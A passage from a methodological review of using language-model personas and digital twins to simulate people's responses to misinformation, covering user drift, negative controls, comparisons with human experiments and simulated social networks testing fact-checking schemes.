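Political personas show similar faults. *Green Bots versus Red Bots* (Al Ali, Muntean and colleagues, 2026), a study of online influence campaigns, compared such personas with human data. The personas captured broad party leanings but varied too little within each political group and reproduced ideological stereotypes.

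These distortions can change a decision. Chen and colleagues imagined a team that wants to direct a campaign at the demographic group that holds an attitude most strongly. The models exaggerated the gaps between groups two- to fourfold and picked the wrong group in 50% to 72% of cases. In up to 41% of cases in the international survey, they produced a gap of at least 25 percentage points where the real gap was no more than 10. A health agency that used personas to decide who most needs a correction could make the same mistake and spend its budget on a group that only fits the stereotype of people who believe false claims.

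### What a matching average establishes

When personas and real people give the same answers on average, the match is useful evidence for questions about averages. If personas have correctly predicted how many people believe each of a range of claims, and the researchers did not use those claims to build the personas, a team can reasonably use the personas to estimate belief in similar claims among the same population. For example, the team might drop headlines that almost everyone will reject before paying for a survey. The tested claims must include some that many people believe, because almost any model that tends to rate claims as false will do well on the rest.

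Very different populations can have the same average belief in rumours. Average belief is 20% if everyone believes one rumour in five, and also if a fifth of people believe every rumour and the rest believe none. A general warning makes more sense in the first population, and help for a small group makes more sense in the second. To tell them apart, researchers need to compare the spread of answers and check whether the same people keep believing false claims.

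Researchers also need to check that each persona's answers are consistent with one another. *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?* (2025) reports that agents' answers can match those of their human counterparts and still be internally inconsistent. A persona might say that it distrusts health officials and then accept their correction without hesitation. Each answer could be typical of people in general, but the combination would mislead anyone studying how distrust affects responses to corrections.

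A match at one moment also doesn't show how people will respond to something new. In 1,080 structured dialogues run by Al Ali and colleagues, agents followed the patterns that theory predicts but changed their beliefs more than people do. Studies that use personas that are too easily persuaded will probably overestimate both the harm done by a false claim and the benefit of correcting it. Even a digital twin, a persona built from one real person's earlier answers, could start with that person's actual opinion and then change it too much. Only an experiment that measures the change in both people and personas can detect this.

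## Why a simulated experiment may not hold its users constant

Researchers usually estimate a treatment effect by running the same personas with and without an intervention and comparing the answers. This can work even if the personas are poor copies of people, because subtracting one result from the other removes any error that is the same in both conditions. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), drawing on Perkowski (2025), explains that this reasoning assumes the simulation's errors do not favour one condition over the other.

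In *The Illusion of Intervention*, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) argue that simulated experiments often fail to hold users constant because the intervention can change whom the model is simulating, which they call user drift. An intervention such as a warning label can't change a human participant's age or what they read last year. But a simulated user exists only as text, usually a short persona prompt followed by the intervention, and the model infers the missing details from both.

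In one example, a model plays a 30-year-old man who talks to one of two health coaches. The model may continue as a serious athlete if the coach discusses exercise in technical terms, or as someone less active if the coach keeps to generalities. If the man reports more satisfaction with the less technical coach, that coach may be better, or the model may have simulated someone who is easier to please.

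Models can make inferences of this kind. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, tested GPT-4o on comments from about 2,000 Reddit users, whom the researchers had classified as Republicans or Democrats by their activity in partisan forums. Using only comments from non-political forums, the model scored 0.80 on a measure of accuracy where guessing scores 0.5. The model was asked to make the inference, so this result does not show that models do so unprompted while playing a persona.

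Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, had already found the problem in simulated shopping. In the 2025 version of their paper, they gave GPT-4o mini the current price of a grocery product and asked it for other details. When they raised the price, the model also raised its figures for what the customer had paid last time, what a rival brand cost and how many days remained before the product expired. These links are plausible in real shops, but an experiment on prices should change only the price. The simulated demand was also implausible. Across 40 products, about 1,000 Americans became less willing to buy as prices rose, while the simulated customers became more willing at first and then less.

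### Two averages that should be the same

Lin and colleagues describe drift as a difference between two averages. In a randomised experiment on people, the expected outcome under condition a is

E[Y(a) | L] = ∫ E[Y | A = a, X, L] P(X | L) dX

In a simulated experiment it is

E[Y | A = a, L] = ∫ E[Y | A = a, X, L] P(X | A = a, L) dX

A is the intervention, coded, for example, 1 for a conspiratorial feed and 0 for a neutral one, and a is either value. Y is the outcome, such as belief in a claim, and Y(a) is the outcome a user would have under condition a. X is the user's full set of traits, and L is the traits stated in the persona prompt. E means the average, and the vertical bar means "given", so P(X | L) is how common each full set of traits is among users who fit the prompt. The integral, ∫ … dX, adds up the average outcomes for all sets of traits, weighted by how common each set is.

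The two expressions differ only in those weights. Random assignment gives both groups of people the same mix of traits, P(X | L). In the simulation the mix is P(X | A = a, L), which can change with the intervention. Language models learn mostly from records of ordinary life, where people choose much of what they read and watch. In those records, someone with a conspiratorial feed probably liked such content already, so it is reasonable for the model to infer that preference from the feed. That inference is wrong in an experiment, where the researchers choose the feed.

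An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose that heavy consumers of conspiracy content believe a false claim with probability 0.6 and light consumers with probability 0.2, and that the true effect of a conspiratorial feed is to raise both probabilities by 0.05. If the persona prompt doesn't specify the user's group, suppose the model simulates a heavy consumer 80% of the time when the feed is conspiratorial and 40% of the time when it is neutral.

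| Feed | Inferred share of heavy consumers | Belief, heavy consumers | Belief, light consumers | Average belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 40% | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Conspiratorial | 80% | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.57 |

The simulated effect is 0.57 − 0.36 = 0.21, about four times the true effect. If the share of heavy consumers had stayed at 40%, average belief under the conspiratorial feed would have been 0.41, giving an effect of 0.05. The remaining 0.16 is drift, because the model replaced light consumers with heavy ones. Running more personas would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the drift.

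Drift can also hide an effect or reverse it. Suppose a warning label lowers belief by 0.05 in both groups, but the model treats the label as a sign that the user often sees dubious posts. It infers a heavy consumer 60% of the time with the label and 40% without it. Average belief is then 0.39 with the label and 0.36 without, so the label appears to raise belief even though it lowers belief in both groups.

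### Asking about traits that cannot change

Researchers cannot observe drift directly, because the model's output never includes every trait it has inferred. Lin and colleagues instead ask the model about traits the intervention could not have altered, such as the persona's race. If the answers differ between conditions, the simulated population has probably changed.

Epidemiologists call such measures negative control outcomes. According to *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026), a negative control must be unaffected by the intervention and open to the same biases as the main outcome. In a study of false vaccine claims, a persona's vaccinations last year could serve well, because a post cannot change them and they are related to belief in the claims. Trust in doctors would be a poor choice, since a false claim might really lower it. Eye colour would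 meet the first requirement but would probably reveal no bias.

Lin and colleagues compare the answers using the total variation distance:

TVD = ½ Σ |P(Z = z | A = 1, L) − P(Z = z | A = 0, L)|

Z is the negative control outcome, and the sum covers every possible answer z. The distance is 0 when the answers have the same distribution in both conditions and 1 when no answer occurs in both. In the feed example, a question about past viewing would give ½(|0.8 − 0.4| + |0.2 − 0.6|) = 0.4.

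Lin and colleagues point out that chance alone pushes the measured distance above zero. For a yes-or-no question with evenly split answers, two batches of 30 answers will differ by about 0.10 on average even without drift, and two batches of five by about 0.25. Averaging over many personas doesn't remove this excess. Researchers can estimate it by comparing two batches from the same condition.

Even a real difference does not show how biased the main result is. In the feed example, the distance of 0.4 produced a bias of 0.16 because heavy and light consumers also differed by 0.4 in how often they believed the claim. If they had believed it equally often, the same drift would have caused no bias. *Negative controls*, an article on the method's limits, adds that measurement error can also cause a shift, and that opposing biases can cancel and leave no visible shift.

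### How much drift the experiments found

Lin and colleagues tested six models: Gemini 3 Flash, Gemma-4-31B, the much smaller Gemma-3-4B, GPT-OSS-20B and two versions of Qwen3-30B. They gave most models 100 personas, described only by age and sex, and ran each persona 30 times in each condition. To save computing time, they gave Gemini 10 personas with five runs each.

In a survey experiment, the persona read a statement for or against making border security a priority, then said how high a priority the government should give to reducing illegal immigration. In two other experiments, the persona asked a chatbot for a book or a film. The researchers had told the chatbot to discuss a particular title with a positive or negative bias, and the persona then rated how likely it was to read or watch that title. The researchers put each negative control question in a separate branch of the conversation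 so that one answer could not influence another.

The simulated users' answers about supposedly fixed traits differed between conditions in all three experiments. In the survey, most models drifted by similar amounts, and Gemma-3-4B drifted most. With books and films, drift varied widely, and GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-3-4B drifted very little for films.

Some of the difference in the survey may be a real effect of the statements. The negative controls included the persona's political ideology and the priority it gave to dealing with terrorism, and an argument about national security could change a real person's answers to both. Race and citizenship are safer controls. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that demographic questions can miss drift, but that the intervention itself may change answers to questions closer to the topic.

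One hypothesis is that more capable models drift more because they are better at inferring context. The film results fit this hypothesis, since the two models with the least drift were the worst at remembering their own persona after a conversation. But the smallest model drifted most in the survey, so the evidence is mixed.

### Writing more traits into the persona

To fix this, Lin and colleagues propose stating more of the traits that the model would otherwise infer. If the distance is too large, they ask the persona about further traits in both conditions. For each persona they pick one of the answers at random, write it into the prompt for both conditions and run the experiment again. In the feed example, this would make 60% of the personas heavy consumers under either feed. Average belief would be 0.44 with the neutral feed and 0.49 with the conspiratorial one, which recovers the true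 effect of 0.05.

The 60% still comes from the model, not from data on real users. This doesn't distort the average effect here, because the feed affects both groups equally, but it would if heavy consumers reacted more strongly.

Lin and colleagues added traits to the personas two at a time. They began with region, income, education, marital status and religion, then moved to 20 questions chosen for the topic, such as whether the persona thought US borders were secure. In the survey, drift eventually fell. For several models, including Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3, it first rose when the researchers added region, income, education and marital status, then fell when they added religion and the topic questions. With books and films, drift clearly fell for some models, such as Gemma-4-31B, but hardly changed for GPT-OSS-20B.

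The estimated effects of the interventions changed over the first few rounds and then settled, which suggests that drift had distorted the early estimates. A stable estimate can still be wrong, however, and the study had no human results to compare it with. Gemini's survey effect settled near zero, probably because the model was trained to stay neutral on political topics. Adding traits can also change the overall population, as it did for Gemma-4-31B on some measures. The personas may then match across conditions but no longer resemble the people the researchers wanted to study.

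Gui and Toubia compared simulated purchases with those of real survey participants and found that extra traits can make predictions worse. With 14 demographic traits in the prompt, the average error in purchase probability was 0.225. Adding a score for how readily the person spends money reduced it to 0.097, but another 15 traits, including financial literacy and personality, raised it to 0.193. They suggest that a model gives too much weight to whatever the prompt mentions. For example, when they stated a rival brand's price, simulated customers bought Coca-Cola if and only if it cost no more than the rival. Choi and colleagues' personas similarly followed their profiles too closely.

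Gui and Toubia prefer to tell the model that the researchers set the price at random, so that it doesn't infer anything from the price. This reduced the error in every model they tested, by between 1% and more than 60%. But the new prompt also asked the model to predict a customer's behaviour as an expert instead of playing the customer, which may account for part of the gain. For GPT-4o mini, the error fell only from 0.532 to 0.397, which is still very large. Revealing the design can also bias the results, because a model that identifies the prompt as an experiment may produce the expected outcome. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, argue that a model may miss what the treatment is meant to change if the prompt leaves out the design, but may react to details of the setup if the prompt includes it.

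### An effect that nobody wrote

Circularity reproduces an effect that researchers built into the persona, but drift can create one that nobody intended, even when the prompt is neutral. That effect may even contradict the researchers' hypothesis, as when the warning label appeared to backfire.

Deleting a biased instruction and rerunning the simulation therefore does not rule out drift, and could increase it, since a shorter prompt leaves more for the model to infer. Using the same personas in both conditions does not prevent drift either, because only their descriptions are identical.

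### Whether an engineered bias removes drift

An engineered bias could reduce drift because it states a trait that the model might otherwise infer. If researchers described every persona in the feed example as a heavy consumer of conspiracy content, and the model behaved accordingly, belief would be 0.60 under one feed and 0.65 under the other. The simulated effect would then be correct for heavy consumers.

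A strong instruction can also eliminate drift by fixing the persona's answer almost completely. Suppose the persona must accept anything that fits its views, and belief is 0.98 under the neutral feed and 0.99 under the conspiratorial one. The instruction has then removed most of the real effect along with the drift.

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, found something similar with a simpler trait. They changed a persona's appetite for risk and checked whether unrelated choices changed too, such as a preference for a bright or a muted phone case. They tested five open models on 477 scenarios and counted a shift when the probabilities of the two choices moved by more than 15 percentage points. When the prompt stated a definite preference on the unrelated choice, at most 3.6% of scenarios shifted. When it stated that the persona had no preference,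 between 37.7% and 76.3% shifted, depending on the model.

To find out why, Ren and colleagues altered the models' internal processing. The results suggest that a model still uses the persona's appetite for risk when it chooses a phone case, but a stated preference mostly hides this unwanted influence by adding a much stronger push towards one option. In one model, stating certain preferences also weakened the intended effect of the risk trait by 18%.

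Ren and colleagues varied the persona, not an intervention, so their results apply to misinformation experiments only by inference. If the pattern carries over, strongly biased personas would look stable while simulated ordinary users with no firm view kept drifting. Researchers comparing the two groups might then mistake the difference in drift for an effect of the bias. The groups might also differ in other traits that the model associates with the bias.

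Asking personas about their assigned traits would not reveal the problem. In another experiment, Ren and colleagues had personas choose between a volatile and a stable investment fund, and told them they had no colour preference and that the brochure colours were random. Switching which fund had the bright brochure still changed the average estimated effect of risk appetite from 95.0 to 69.5 percentage points. In two of the models with large gaps between these estimates, personas correctly reported having no colour preference at least 97% of the time.

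## Simulated effects compared with experiments on people

Researchers can expose errors like these by running the same experiment on people and on personas, then comparing how much each group changes. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran 19 such studies for *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* and registered their analysis plans in advance. They used digital twins, each built from one real person's earlier answers.

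### How closely digital twins match people

The participants came from a panel of more than 2,000 Americans. Each had spent almost two and a half hours answering 500 questions on demographics, personality, reasoning ability and economic preferences, along with classic psychology experiments. To create each person's twin, the researchers put all of that person's answers into a prompt of about 128,000 characters. GPT-4.1 then completed the same new questionnaire as that person, in the same experimental condition.

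Across 164 outcomes, a twin's answer differed from its human's answer by a quarter of the scale on average, which Peng and colleagues report as 75% accuracy. Random answers would have scored 63%. Panel members who had repeated an earlier set of tasks matched their own previous answers with 82% accuracy. Twins given only 14 demographic facts were about as accurate as twins given the full data.

Including the 500 answers in the prompt did help to tell people apart. It raised the correlation between twins and people, though the average was still only 0.20. Peng and colleagues illustrate the difference with two people who rate their lack of control over life as 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic twins might both answer 3, while full twins might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is one point off in both cases, but only the full twins' answers put the two people in the right order.

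The twins' average answer was typically 0.35 standard deviations from the human average. Peng and colleagues liken this to the error from surveying only about ten people. The longer prompts did not reduce the gap, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better overall than GPT-4.1.

Peng and colleagues describe five distortions in the twins' answers.

| Distortion | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Too little individuality | Twins varied less than people on 154 of 164 outcomes, and their answers were closer to those of a model with no personal information than to their humans' |
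| Stereotyping | Twins' answers were closer still to those of twins that knew only demographics |
| Uneven representation | Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance |
| Ideological bias | Twins trusted other people more than their humans did, and worried less about targeted advertising and hiring algorithms |
| Too much rationality | Twins knew the answers to factual questions that many people got wrong |

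The evidence for stereotyping is weaker than the evidence for the other distortions. A full twin's prompt contains everything in the demographic twin's prompt, so the two would probably give similar answers even if the model used the other details sensibly. The last distortion, excess knowledge, matters most for misinformation because a twin may identify a false claim that its human would believe.

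### An accuracy reminder that worked only on the twins

One of the 19 studies tested accuracy prompts, which had improved sharing discernment in earlier experiments on people. In this study, 1,003 people and their simulated twins rated how likely they were to share each of eight true and eight false headlines, on a scale from 1 to 6. The researchers chose entertaining headlines with little connection to politics, such as a false one about pink bananas that taste of cotton candy and a true one about a stolen gold toilet.

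One group went straight to the headlines. The others first did a short task, either a reminder about accuracy or a comparison task about humour. The table shows how much each task changed discernment, in points on the sharing scale, relative to the group with no task.

| Task before the headlines | People | Twins |
|---|---|---|
| Rate how funny another headline is | −0.14 | +0.06 |
| Rate how accurate other headlines are | +0.05 | +0.61 |
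| Say whether it is important to share only accurate content | +0.03 | +0.44 |

Both reminders significantly improved the twins' discernment, but neither had a significant effect on people. The human data are compatible with a benefit of up to about 0.25 points from rating accuracy, but not with one as large as the twins showed. After rating accuracy, twins became about 0.35 points less willing to share false headlines and 0.27 points more willing to share true ones, while people hardly changed on either.

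In the group with no task, people and twins both showed almost no discernment. A team that compared them only in that group would have found a close match on this measure and no sign that the twins would respond so differently to a reminder. A platform that relied on the twins might then have added accuracy reminders to an entertainment feed, where the reminders would probably have had little effect.

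Peng and colleagues suggest that people share funny stories for pleasure even when reminded about accuracy, and that this motive doesn't affect twins. But GPT-4.1 may also have learned from published studies that accuracy reminders work, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations. Every true headline was attributed to a source such as the BBC or *The Wall Street Journal*, and every false one to a source such as Reddit or *The National Enquirer*. The reminder may therefore also have made twins give more weight to the source than to the claim. People rated the first group of sources far more trustworthy, but the reminder did not make them act on that judgment.

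### Why famous effects are weak tests

Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023), in *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, reported a more encouraging match on the illusory truth effect, in which repeated claims seem truer. They recruited 1,000 people in the UK and simulated 1,000 participants with GPT-3. The simulated participants had no personas, so they were 1,000 runs of one model with different selections of statements.

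Each participant rated 32 statements, such as "Death Metal is very popular in Finland", for truth, interest, mood or importance. They then rated a second set of 32, half of which were repeated from the first. GPT-3 has no memory of earlier prompts, so the researchers listed its first ratings in the second prompt.

Griffin and colleagues described the increase in a statement's truth rating after an earlier exposure as

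increase = offset + tilt × (r − 3.5)

Here r is the average rating from participants who had not seen the statement before, and 3.5 is the middle of the scale from 1 to 6. The offset was 0.26 for people and 0.54 for GPT-3, and the tilt was −0.15 for people and −0.18 for GPT-3. For a doubtful statement with an r of 2, these values give an increase of about 0.49 in people and 0.81 in GPT-3, compared with about 0.04 and 0.27 for a plausible statement with an r of 5.

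GPT-3 also showed no effect in the same cases as people. For both, earlier exposure to a statement did not raise ratings of interest, mood or importance, and it did not raise truth ratings if they had already rated the statement for truth. According to Griffin and colleagues, no earlier study of the effect had tested all these combinations, so GPT-3 could not have copied the whole pattern from the literature. But a model can easily match people when there is no effect to reproduce, and the one effect GPT-3 had to reproduce has been well known since 1977.

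Reproducing a famous effect is weak evidence that a model responds to influence as people do, because the model may have learned the effect from its training data. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a model responds as people do, and that such a model would reproduce a given human effect 90% of the time. A model that does not respond like people might still reproduce a famous effect 80% of the time, but an unfamiliar one only 30% of the time. Seeing the famous effect should then raise the researcher's confidence from 50% to 53%, while seeing the unfamiliar one should raise it to 75%.

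The digital twins gave misleading results even for well-known effects. Peng and colleagues tested the default effect, the tendency to keep whichever option is already selected, with a classic question about organ donation and a less familiar one about green energy. The twins showed a strong effect for organ donation and none for green energy, while people showed the reverse. The twins also failed to show the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly inferior product makes a similar but better one more popular. Marketing researchers have known about this effect since 1982, and the human participants did show it.

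An effect that surprised researchers should be a better test. Griffin and colleagues therefore also simulated an experiment in which 7,286 people in 15 European countries read a news article about falling purchasing power. Some versions blamed politicians, immigrants or both. Contrary to the original researchers' theory, blaming immigrants made the article less persuasive, and GPT-3 reproduced this result. However, the human study was published in 2020, so it may have been in the model's training data.

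GPT-3 also greatly exaggerated the effects. On a seven-point scale, blaming immigrants lowered agreement by 0.12 points in people and 0.93 in GPT-3, while blaming politicians raised it by 0.08 in people and 0.48 in GPT-3. Among people, blaming either group increased willingness to act on the article more in readers who already felt unfairly treated by society. The simulated readers did not show this pattern, so a team using them to find the most easily mobilised readers would have missed those who felt unfairly treated.

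Later models did not reproduce the illusory truth result consistently. Bouleimen and colleagues tested four models with the same 100 statements in a simulated news feed, and recommend Gemma as the closest to human behaviour. Gemma's truth ratings rose by about one point out of seven, but its ratings of mood and importance also rose by more than half a point. The people tested by Griffin and colleagues showed no increase on either. The feed repeated each statement five times, so finding out how large the effect should be would require a new experiment on people with the same feed.

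### Pictures and the sharing of false news

Without a human comparison group, researchers can mistake a model's behaviour for a human bias. In *Images Amplify Misinformation Sharing in Vision-Language Models*, Plebe, Douglas and colleagues (2025) tested four models that process both pictures and text. They used 500 political news items that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had assessed, half of them false. The models predicted whether a user would share each item, with and without its picture. The user either had one of 24 personas, including a narcissist and a young person, or had no profile.

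Pictures raised the sharing rate by a relative 14.5% for false news and 5.3% for true news, so a 40% sharing rate for false news would rise to about 46%. This difference between false and true news appeared in three of the models but not in Claude 3 Haiku. Adding a blank image had no significant effect, which suggests the models were responding to what the pictures showed.

But the prompt may have produced part of the increase. It told the model to reason step by step as the user, and one step was to identify elements of the accompanying image "that support the message". The model could not find such elements in an item without a picture or in the blank image, so the blank image does not rule out this explanation.

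Plebe and colleagues conclude that the models replicate human-like biases. They compare the models' overall effect size, 0.20, with effect sizes of 0.25 to 0.29 that they estimated from two published studies of people. Those studies measured whether pictures made claims seem truer, not whether people shared them, and what people believe often differs from what they share. To test the conclusion, researchers would need to show people the same items, with and without the pictures, and ask what they would share.

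### Predicting which interventions work

The best evidence for simulated experiments is a much larger comparison by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024), *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. They collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 treatment effects and 105,165 participants. They had GPT-4 simulate how such samples would answer in each condition, then calculated the differences between conditions. The simulated effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones and predicted them at least as well as human forecasters did.

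The version later published in *Nature*, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (2026), covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. It also addresses the concern that GPT-4 had seen the results in its training data. Correlations between predicted and measured effects stayed high for studies that were unpublished and not online at GPT-4's training cutoff. GPT-4 must therefore do more than repeat the results of particular experiments, although it could still have drawn on research about similar ones.

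Even so, GPT-4 systematically overestimated the size of the effects. The correlation can be high despite this error. Suppose three warning labels reduce belief in a false claim by 1, 2 and 4 points, and a simulation predicts 3, 6 and 12. The correlation is perfect, but a platform that needs a reduction of at least 5 points to justify the cost would adopt the second or third label based on the simulation, and neither achieves that reduction.

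The digital twins suggest that the exaggeration varies, which makes it harder to correct with a modest amount of human data. When Peng and colleagues asked participants to write about a time they felt grateful, feelings of gratitude rose 1.6 times as much in twins as in people. Writing about a loss of control had about three times as much effect on twins as on people. A digital certificate of authenticity made people value a luxury product more but had no effect on twins. Twins also matched people less well when the questions varied between participants, which may be partly due to user drift.

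Some researchers therefore propose using simulations only to rank interventions. *This human study did not involve human subjects* warns that such a ranking is less precise than it looks, and that only comparisons with human data can show how much less. The *Nature* study makes this comparison for 15 megastudies, which are experiments that test many interventions side by side. Across their 606 effects, GPT-4's correlations were lower than in the main set, though similar to those of pooled expert forecasts. A platform choosing between several warning labels is also comparing interventions, so these lower correlations are probably the better guide for it.

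### Realistic answers with the wrong effect

Researchers who have no experiment on people to compare with often check whether simulated answers resemble people's answers. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether this check identifies the simulations that estimate treatment effects accurately. The following invented example shows how the check can fail, using average belief in a false claim on a scale from 0 to 100.

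| | Without correction | With correction | Effect | Average error in belief | Error in effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 42 | 40 | −2 | | |
| Simulation A | 47 | 41 | −6 | 3 | 4 |
| Simulation B | 57 | 55 | −2 | 15 | 0 |

Simulation A produces much more realistic answers than Simulation B, but its estimate of the correction's effect is three times the real effect. Simulation B's personas are all too gullible, but its estimate is exactly right because the error is the same in both conditions and cancels out when they are compared.

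Li and Ji used data from an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries had received either one of 11 messages about climate change or no message. They simulated each participant with GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. The simulated answers were off by 24 to 26 points out of 100, only slightly worse than the predictions of two regression models fitted to human data (23 to 24). But the simulated treatment effects were off by about 9 points, twice the regressions' error.

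Making simulated answers more realistic could make estimates of treatment effects less accurate. Li and Ji chose prompts using only participants who had received no message, as a team without experimental results would have to. The prompt that best matched individual answers, which gave the model examples from similar people, increased the error in the treatment effect in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude's estimates of environmental action, the error rose from 8 points to 44. Another prompt, which asked the models to reason from a theory of environmental behaviour, reduced the error in eight of the nine, but researchers judging prompts by realism would have had no consistent reason to choose it.

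Across countries, the correlation between errors in answers and errors in effects was only 0.10. Noise may partly explain this weak correlation, since the experiment averaged about 80 people per condition in each country, which leaves the human effects uncertain. But noise is a poor explanation for the jump from 8 points to 44.

The simulated participants also acted too consistently on their beliefs. The correlation between believing in climate change and taking environmental action was 0.11 in people, but 0.39 in GPT-4o mini's answers and 0.75 when the theory-based prompt was used. Choi and colleagues found the same fault, with personas nearly always sharing what they believed.

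When Li and Ji edited three of the messages to argue the opposite, the simulated effect on beliefs generally shifted in the expected direction, but the effect on action showed no consistent pattern. Simulated beliefs may therefore be a better guide to an intervention's effects than simulated behaviour. The results also varied with the type of experiment, but the link between realistic answers and accurate effects was also weak in two further datasets, one of which came from a test of six ways of preparing people in 12 countries to resist climate disinformation.

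### Two experiments a simulation should reproduce

Two experiments on people are demanding tests for personas that talk to chatbots. Costello and colleagues (2026) had a chatbot argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 people. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied 3,160 people. In one condition, a chatbot covertly argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation shifted it by 21.

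No one appears to have published a matching simulation of either experiment. A simulation of the conspiracy experiment would have to reproduce the changes in belief both toward and away from the theory. A persona might readily accept a debunking and resist an argument for the theory because the underlying model already treats the theory as false. Testing only the debunking conversations could make such a persona look realistic.

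The opinion experiment would test whether personas can resist persuasion as well as give in to it. With an error of 9 points, typical of the models that Li and Ji tested, the effect of the open conversation would still be clear. But the same error could make the 1-point effect of covert persuasion look like a 10-point effect, or make the chatbot appear to have moved people's opinions in the opposite direction.

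Simulating eight weeks also requires deciding what the persona remembers. If researchers put every past conversation in the prompt, the persona has access to all the covert arguments at once, while a real user may have skimmed or forgotten most of them. If they include only a summary, whoever writes it decides which arguments to keep. Either choice could largely determine how much the persona's opinion changes, so researchers would need to choose before comparing the result with the human figure of 1 point.

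## Simulated social networks compared with real platforms

Many policy questions about misinformation, such as how far a false story spreads or whether a different feed would reduce polarisation, concern whole platforms. To study these questions, researchers connect personas into a simulated social network, where each persona's reactions change what the others see.

A simulation of this kind starts with personas and a follower graph, which records who follows whom. In each round, a feed rule selects the posts each persona sees, often a mix of posts from accounts it follows and popular posts from accounts it doesn't follow. The language model receives the persona's profile and feed, sometimes with a summary of its earlier behaviour, and outputs an action such as liking, sharing or following. The program then updates the graph and the counts of likes and shares, which affects the feeds in the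 next round. After dozens or thousands of rounds, researchers measure how far posts have spread or how segregated the network has become.

### How small errors grow or cancel

Suppose that everyone who shares a false story exposes four new people to it, and that each of them shares it with probability p. Each share then leads to 4p more shares on average. As long as 4p is less than 1, the expected total number of shares, including the first, is

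total = 1 / (1 − 4p)

If real people share the story with probability p = 0.20, it gets 5 shares. If personas share it with probability 0.24, it gets 25, so overstating the probability by a fifth produces five times as many shares. Above 0.25 the formula no longer applies, and the story can keep spreading until there are no new people to reach.

Opposite errors in personas' sharing rates can cancel out. If half the personas share with probability 0.24 and the other half with 0.16, the expected total is still 5 when everyone has four followers. But if the first half have six followers each and the second half two, the total rises to nearly 8 (assuming the story is equally likely to reach either half). A simulation can therefore match the average user's sharing rate but get the spread wrong if it misjudges the best-connected users. Choi and colleagues, whose personas were little influenced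 by their contacts, warn that such simulations may mischaracterise what drives misinformation.

In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) told the model Mistral 7B how many accounts it followed and how many of those had shared a political post, then asked whether it would share the post too. The model almost never did when 2 of 10 contacts had shared it. When 20 of 100 had, which is the same proportion, it shared between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post.

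They then ran networks of 1,000 such agents and tried to predict the results from a simplified reaction that depended only on the proportion. For three posts, the simplified version predicted that sharing would take off from fewer initial sharers than it needed. For a post about gun rights on a sparse network, it failed to predict a large cascade. No people took part, so the study can't show how human sharing works. Because the direction of the error changed with the post, researchers could not fix it with a single correction factor.

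### Fact-checking among agents that avoid false news

*MOSAIC* (Liu, Le and colleagues, 2025; a different team from the one behind CoBRA) compared simulated agents with real users before testing fact-checking schemes. The team surveyed 204 Americans about their demographics, values and habits, and built a GPT-4o persona from each person's answers. The people and personas then reacted to the same 30 posts, 10% of which were false. On average, a post got 2.17 more likes and 0.80 more shares from the people, and 1.87 more comments from the personas. Only the difference in shares was statistically significant, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the personas closely mirror human engagement.

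That conclusion is too strong for a misinformation study. With so few posts, a real difference could easily fail to reach significance. The comparison also pooled true and false posts, so personas that treated true stories as people do and ignored every false one would have looked almost as good.

The fact-checking simulations began with 50 agents and ran for 40 rounds, with about one false story in every ten posts. In one version, nobody checked facts. In another, agents could add notes to misleading posts and rate each other's notes, as users of X can. A third used a separate language model as a fact-checker, which prioritized posts with high engagement or user flags and removed those it confidently judged false. A fourth, hybrid version used both the notes and the fact-checker.

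False stories did not spread faster than true ones, even without fact-checking, whereas Vosoughi, Roy and Aral found in 2018 that they did on Twitter. Liu and colleagues suggest that the agents pass over claims they are unsure about, and that safety training makes commercial models reluctant to circulate them. The agents in the fake-news re-run by *The PIMMUR Principles* were similarly cautious once they were no longer told to be biased.

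The table shows how many likes, comments and shares the false posts received, with their percentage of all engagement in brackets.

| Model | No fact-checking | Community notes | Independent fact-checker | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12 (3.4%) | 35 (3.0%) | 374 (5.1%) | 249 (3.4%) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 149 (2.3%) | 125 (1.3%) | 736 (4.8%) | 395 (2.9%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38 (3.3%) | 0 (0%) | 349 (2.5%) | 12 (0.1%) |

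Liu and colleagues report that every scheme suppressed misinformation, but by these counts the independent fact-checker increased engagement with false posts in all three models. They favour the fact-checker because it gave true news the largest lead over false news, and they favour the hybrid for detecting false posts. Of the three schemes, community notes kept engagement with false posts lowest with every model.

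The lead for true news is also hard to attribute to fact-checking. With Claude, the independent fact-checker correctly identified no false posts, yet engagement with true posts rose from 1,120 actions to 13,508, so removing false posts can't explain the increase. When fact-checking was on, the researchers prompted agents to pay more attention to possible misinformation, and this change of wording may have made them more active in general. The results may also vary a lot from run to run, which the published counts do not show.

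The agents' bias against false news further distorts the ranking because it affects the schemes differently. Community notes depend on users noticing falsehoods, so agents that recognise them easily will make notes look more effective than they would be among people. The independent fact-checker starts with posts that have high engagement. If false posts get little engagement, the fact-checker will reach them late or never, and will look less effective than it would on a platform where false posts go viral.

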